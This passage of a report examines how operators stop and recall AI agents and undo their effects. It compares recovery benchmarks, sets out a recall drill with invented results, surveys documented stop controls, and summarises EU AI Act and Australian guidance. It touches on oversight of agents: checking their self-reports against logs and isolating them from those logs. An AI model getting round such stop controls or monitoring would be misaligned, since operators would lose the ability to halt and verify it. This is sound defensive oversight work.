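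The 67% is a win rate rather than a recovery rate, so when both agents fail, the one that fails less badly still counts as the winner. BackBench also gives the agent a description of the harm, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would have noticed it. Many models in SecondChance did nothing about a mistake even after someone had pointed it out, so an absolute measure of success is more useful to an operator deciding whether to leave a repair to the agent.

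### What counts as recovery

Suppose an agent charges a customer twice, notices, refunds the second charge and apologises. UndoBench would count this as a failure because the charge took effect twice. LIMBO would also count the duplicate, but would still credit the agent with completing the task. In SecondChance it could be a complete recovery if the refund put the account into the required state and the agent finished its work. In BackBench the result would depend on which other attempt people compared it with.

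| Benchmark | Starting point | What the agent knows | What counts as recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| UndoBench | An action whose confirmation is lost | It has received an error | The task is done and every effect has happened exactly once |
| SecondChance | A mistake from an earlier attempt | Nothing, or as much as the help reveals | The mistake is corrected, the task is finished and any customer knows about it |
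| BackBench | A computer in a harmful state | What harm has occurred | No fixed standard, since people choose between two attempts |

A high score on one of these benchmarks therefore does little to predict scores on the others. An agent could avoid every duplicate payment and still never tell a customer about a mistake. Benchmarks for agents that operate a desktop use "recovery" in further senses. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents did better when returned to an ideal earlier state than after a simple reset, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers errors in long tasks that cross several applications.

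### What the three benchmarks leave out

None of the three benchmarks tests whether an operator can recall a tree of subagents. In each, a single agent makes the repair in one simulated environment. Every SecondChance checkpoint contains one detected mistake that still needs repair, and UndoBench adds one fault per run. In the launch example, someone would have to find a mail queue, a cloud job, a studio booking and three subagents, then deal with them all at once.

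These benchmarks also start too late to measure cancellation. The harmful action has usually taken effect before recovery begins, so they have no equivalent of the 148 invitations still waiting in the queue. They also don't check for effects that appear after a stop command. Zhu and Wang's tests did, but only on a small scale and with simulated effects.

UndoBench's list of possible faults includes one that occurs while the agent is compensating for an earlier action, but its developers didn't test it. This gap matters because the request to cancel the studio can time out as easily as the request to book it. If the confirmation of a cancellation is lost, the company may still have its booking, and an agent that treats the booking as cancelled and books another date may leave the company paying for both.

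With subagents, the order of the repairs also matters. If the operator cancels the studio while the booking subagent is still running, the subagent may notice that the reservation is gone and book it again. The operator has to stop the subagent first, confirm that none of its requests are still on their way, and only then cancel. A single agent repairing its own mistake can score well on all three benchmarks without having to do this.

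## Testing recall in a working deployment

Operators have to test recall on their own deployment, because whether they can recall a mail queue, a cloud job and several subagents at once depends on the services involved. The drill proposed in this section combines existing methods, but nobody has validated it as a whole.

Testing recall draws partly on *fault injection*, in which engineers deliberately break one part of a system to see how the rest is affected. Netflix made the practice famous by shutting down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. Reid and colleagues recommend similar tests for groups of agents. A tester might make a subagent unavailable, delay a response or return contradictory results, then measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

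The rest comes from disaster-recovery exercises, which also test the staff. Companies usually set two targets for these exercises. The *recovery time objective* is the longest acceptable wait until a system works again, and the *recovery point objective* is the longest period of recent work the company can accept losing. A trial restore at PocketOS could have shown how old its newest usable backup was, and that Crane didn't know who could recover anything newer.

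### Running the drill

The team first lists every type of action the agent can take, when it commits and what remains possible afterwards. For the launch example, with an invented rule that the studio may take up to 24 hours to accept a request, the list looks like this:

| Effect | Commit point | Abort window | Remedy after the commit point | Observers watch until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation emails | The mail service hands over each email | 10 minutes for the first, 3 seconds more for each one after | Send a correction | The queue is empty and no retries remain |
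| Computing cost | The cloud job starts | 4 minutes | None | The job has ended |
| Published video | The job uploads it | 44 minutes | Delete it, though copies may survive | The job has ended |
| Draft posts | The subagent saves the file | None | Restore the earlier file | The subagent has ended |
| Launch page | The subagent saves the page | None | Restore the old page from the repository | The subagent has ended and its credential has expired |
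| Studio booking | The studio accepts the request | Up to 24 hours | Cancel and pay the fee | 24 hours after the last request |

The team then runs a realistic task on test accounts, with email addresses it controls and a stand-in for the studio. The accounts need the same holds, permissions and volume of work as the real ones. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that lost her instruction. Reid and colleagues advise starting with fewer agents and a narrower range of actions, then testing all the agents together in the configuration the company will deploy. A stand-in can't show how the real studio behaves, so the team still has to ask the studio about its rules.

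Each run needs a matching control run in which nobody orders a stop, an idea borrowed from *UndoBench*. Without the control, if the agent simply failed to write an email, testers could mistake that for a successful cancellation.

The team should order the stop at a different time in each run, for example at minutes 2, 5, 12, 21 and 45, so that the operator has different options each time. It should also order stops just before and just after each commit point, where a small delay changes the outcome.

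Tests should also vary how the main agent is stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend that a main agent signal its subagents to shut down when it does, and that subagents have a time limit in case they lose their parent. An orderly stop tests the signal, while killing the main agent's process tests the time limit, because a killed process can't send a signal.

In some runs, the operator shouldn't know that the team has planted a wrong date. In the launch example, noticing the error took far longer than stopping the agent, and an announced drill doesn't measure that delay. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and comparing how many they catch under normal load and with plenty of time. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, likewise advises companies to monitor how often and how quickly people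 override their agents.

After the stop, observers watch the receiving services until every carrier has expired. Zhu and Wang's carriers also include webhooks, which let an event at one service trigger an action at another, and records of requests waiting for a retry. If a job isn't due for a month, observers can check that the scheduler has disabled it. If a service provides no evidence, they should record the result as unknown.

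The observers shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and isolating agents so that they can't write to those logs.

Finally, staff try to undo or compensate for whatever took effect, using only their everyday tools and permissions. Before they start, a colleague makes a few harmless changes to the same files and records so the observers can check whether those changes are still there afterwards.

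### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to last effect | Time of the last effect minus the time of the stop order |
| Late effects | Number of effects after the operator was told that everything had stopped |
| Share accounted for | Dispatched actions whose outcome staff can prove, divided by all dispatched actions |
| Shares cancelled, restored, compensated and irreversible | Actions with each outcome, divided by all dispatched actions |
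| Damage to later work | Number of other people's changes that the restoration removed or altered |
| False all-clears | Runs in which the system reported a complete stop while an effect could still occur, divided by all runs |

The time to last effect is measured from the order to stop, while late effects are counted from the agent's report that it has stopped. An agent that takes a minute to stop and reports success only then is slow but has no late effects. An agent that reports success immediately and keeps acting for another minute is more dangerous, because the operator has stopped watching.

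The team should assign each action exactly one of five outcomes, the fifth being "unaccounted for". Before the drill, it has to decide what counts as acceptable compensation, or it will be tempted to count every apology as a success.

Testers also have to decide what to count. *UndoBench* distinguishes between sending a request, the change the service makes and the result the business wanted. Counting requests would understate the number of emails when one request queues 200 of them, and overstate the number of payments when ten retries with the same idempotency key produce a single payment.

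### A drill with 200 emails, a cloud job and three subagents

All the results in this example are invented. The agent queues 200 emails and starts the cloud job, and its three subagents each dispatch one action: a draft, a page edit and a studio booking. That makes 204 actions if each email counts as one.

The operator orders a stop at minute 12. Five seconds later, the agent's software reports that everything has stopped. The mail service deletes the rest of its queue 35 seconds after the order. By then, 52 emails have gone out, ten of them after the report. Staff terminate the cloud job before it uploads the video. They also restore the earlier draft and the old launch page.

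They also send a correction to the 52 recipients. The team agreed in advance that a correction is acceptable compensation unless the recipient has already spent money that can't be refunded. Three of the simulated recipients have bought non-refundable train tickets.

The booking request is missing from the agent's log, so staff don't know about it. The stand-in studio accepts it at minute 31, when staff think the drill is over. The observers also find that restoring the launch page has erased a colleague's edit from minute 14.

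| Outcome | Actions | Share of 204 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 148 emails and the cloud job | 73.0% |
| Restored | The draft and the launch page | 1.0% |
| Compensated | 49 emails | 24.0% |
| Irreversible | 3 emails | 1.5% |
| Unaccounted for | The studio booking | 0.5% |

Staff can account for 203 of the 204 actions, or 99.5%. Eleven effects (ten emails and the booking) come late, the last of them 19 minutes after the stop order. One piece of later work is damaged, and one all-clear is false.

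If the observers had stopped at minute 13, they would have missed the booking and recorded the last email, sent 33 seconds after the order, as the final effect.

The results suggest three changes. The software should report a complete stop only after the receiving services have confirmed it. The log should include every subagent's requests. Staff should check for later edits before they restore a page.

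### Why one combined score misleads

Staff cancelled, restored or compensated for 200 of the 204 actions, so a single recall score would be 98.0%. A run that left only a harmless typo in four emails uncorrected would get the same score, but there would be no booking to pay for and no colleague's work to redo.

The score also depends on how many easy actions the task contains. If the agent had queued another 1,800 emails and the operator had cancelled them all, the score would rise to 2,000 out of 2,004, or 99.8%, with the same failures. The lost edit doesn't affect the score, because the page counts as restored.

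Averaging over runs creates a similar problem. If the last effect comes 30 seconds after the order in 99 runs and 24 hours after in one, the average is about 15 minutes, though no run took close to that long. Reporting the typical and longest times separately is more useful.

A company should therefore set a separate limit for each measure and break the results down by type of action. It might accept a few emails that need correcting, but no false all-clears and no payments unaccounted for. Even one false all-clear or unaccounted-for payment should fail the drill, however well the other actions went.

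### Zero late effects in 100 runs

Suppose a stop leads to a late effect with probability *p*, independently in each run. The chance of seeing no late effects in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect result, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 runs, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%, or about 3%. A company that orders 200 stops a year could therefore have about six with late effects, despite a perfect drill. Lower limits take many more runs:

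| Runs without a late effect | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies if the team divides 100 runs equally among five stopping times. Each stopping time then has only 20 runs, so a fault that appears only when someone stops the agent at minute 12 could still affect almost 14% of those stops.

Each run counts as one test. The 200 emails in a run share one queue and one stop order, so a single fault could release them all. Counting them as 200 independent tests would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

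Randomly timed stops can also easily miss a fault. If a stop fails only during one half-second of a 45-minute task, 100 stops at random moments have about a 1.8% chance of hitting that half-second at least once. The drill therefore needs stops aimed at the commit points. The team should leave these aimed stops out when it estimates a failure rate, because they are not a random sample of real stops.

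### Documented stop controls

A company that buys an agent can start with the agent's documentation, though it may find little there. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n had no documented stop option even though they act autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

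Stopping everything at once may be quick, but an operator will hesitate to do it if 50 other agents are doing useful work. Some business agents start automatically when an email arrives or a record changes. Ending one run may leave that trigger in place, so the drill should treat the trigger as a carrier.

Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test whether the controls worked. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments, so a missing entry may mean that a control exists but nobody has described it publicly. A documented control may still allow late effects, as Khan found in agent frameworks.

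### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires a way to interrupt an AI system only if the system counts as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

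The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

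Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new copies of an unchanged model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 contains no explicit duty to undo effects outside the system. Reversing an output might mean overturning the refusal of a loan, but that is different from retrieving an email or restoring a customer's database. The Article also doesn't define a "safe state". A regulator could reasonably argue that an agent hasn't reached one while its queued payments are still going out, but the wording doesn't settle this. Other laws may still require a company to compensate people whom its agent has harmed.

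An agent that organises a product launch would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator may have no duty under Article 14 to provide even a stop button.

### Government guidance on reversal

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies published guidance that goes further than Article 14. It recommends that developers make it possible to interrupt an agent during a task and to reverse its actions afterwards. It also recommends that organisations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require a person's approval before high-impact ones. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

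The guidance also recommends versioning and rollback to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours". This is useful after a faulty update, but it does not restore the records the agent has changed.

The guidance recommends, on a voluntary basis, that organisations develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent. It sets no maximum time for a stop and no minimum share of actions that must be reversible. An operator has to choose those limits, and the drill can show whether the deployment meets them.
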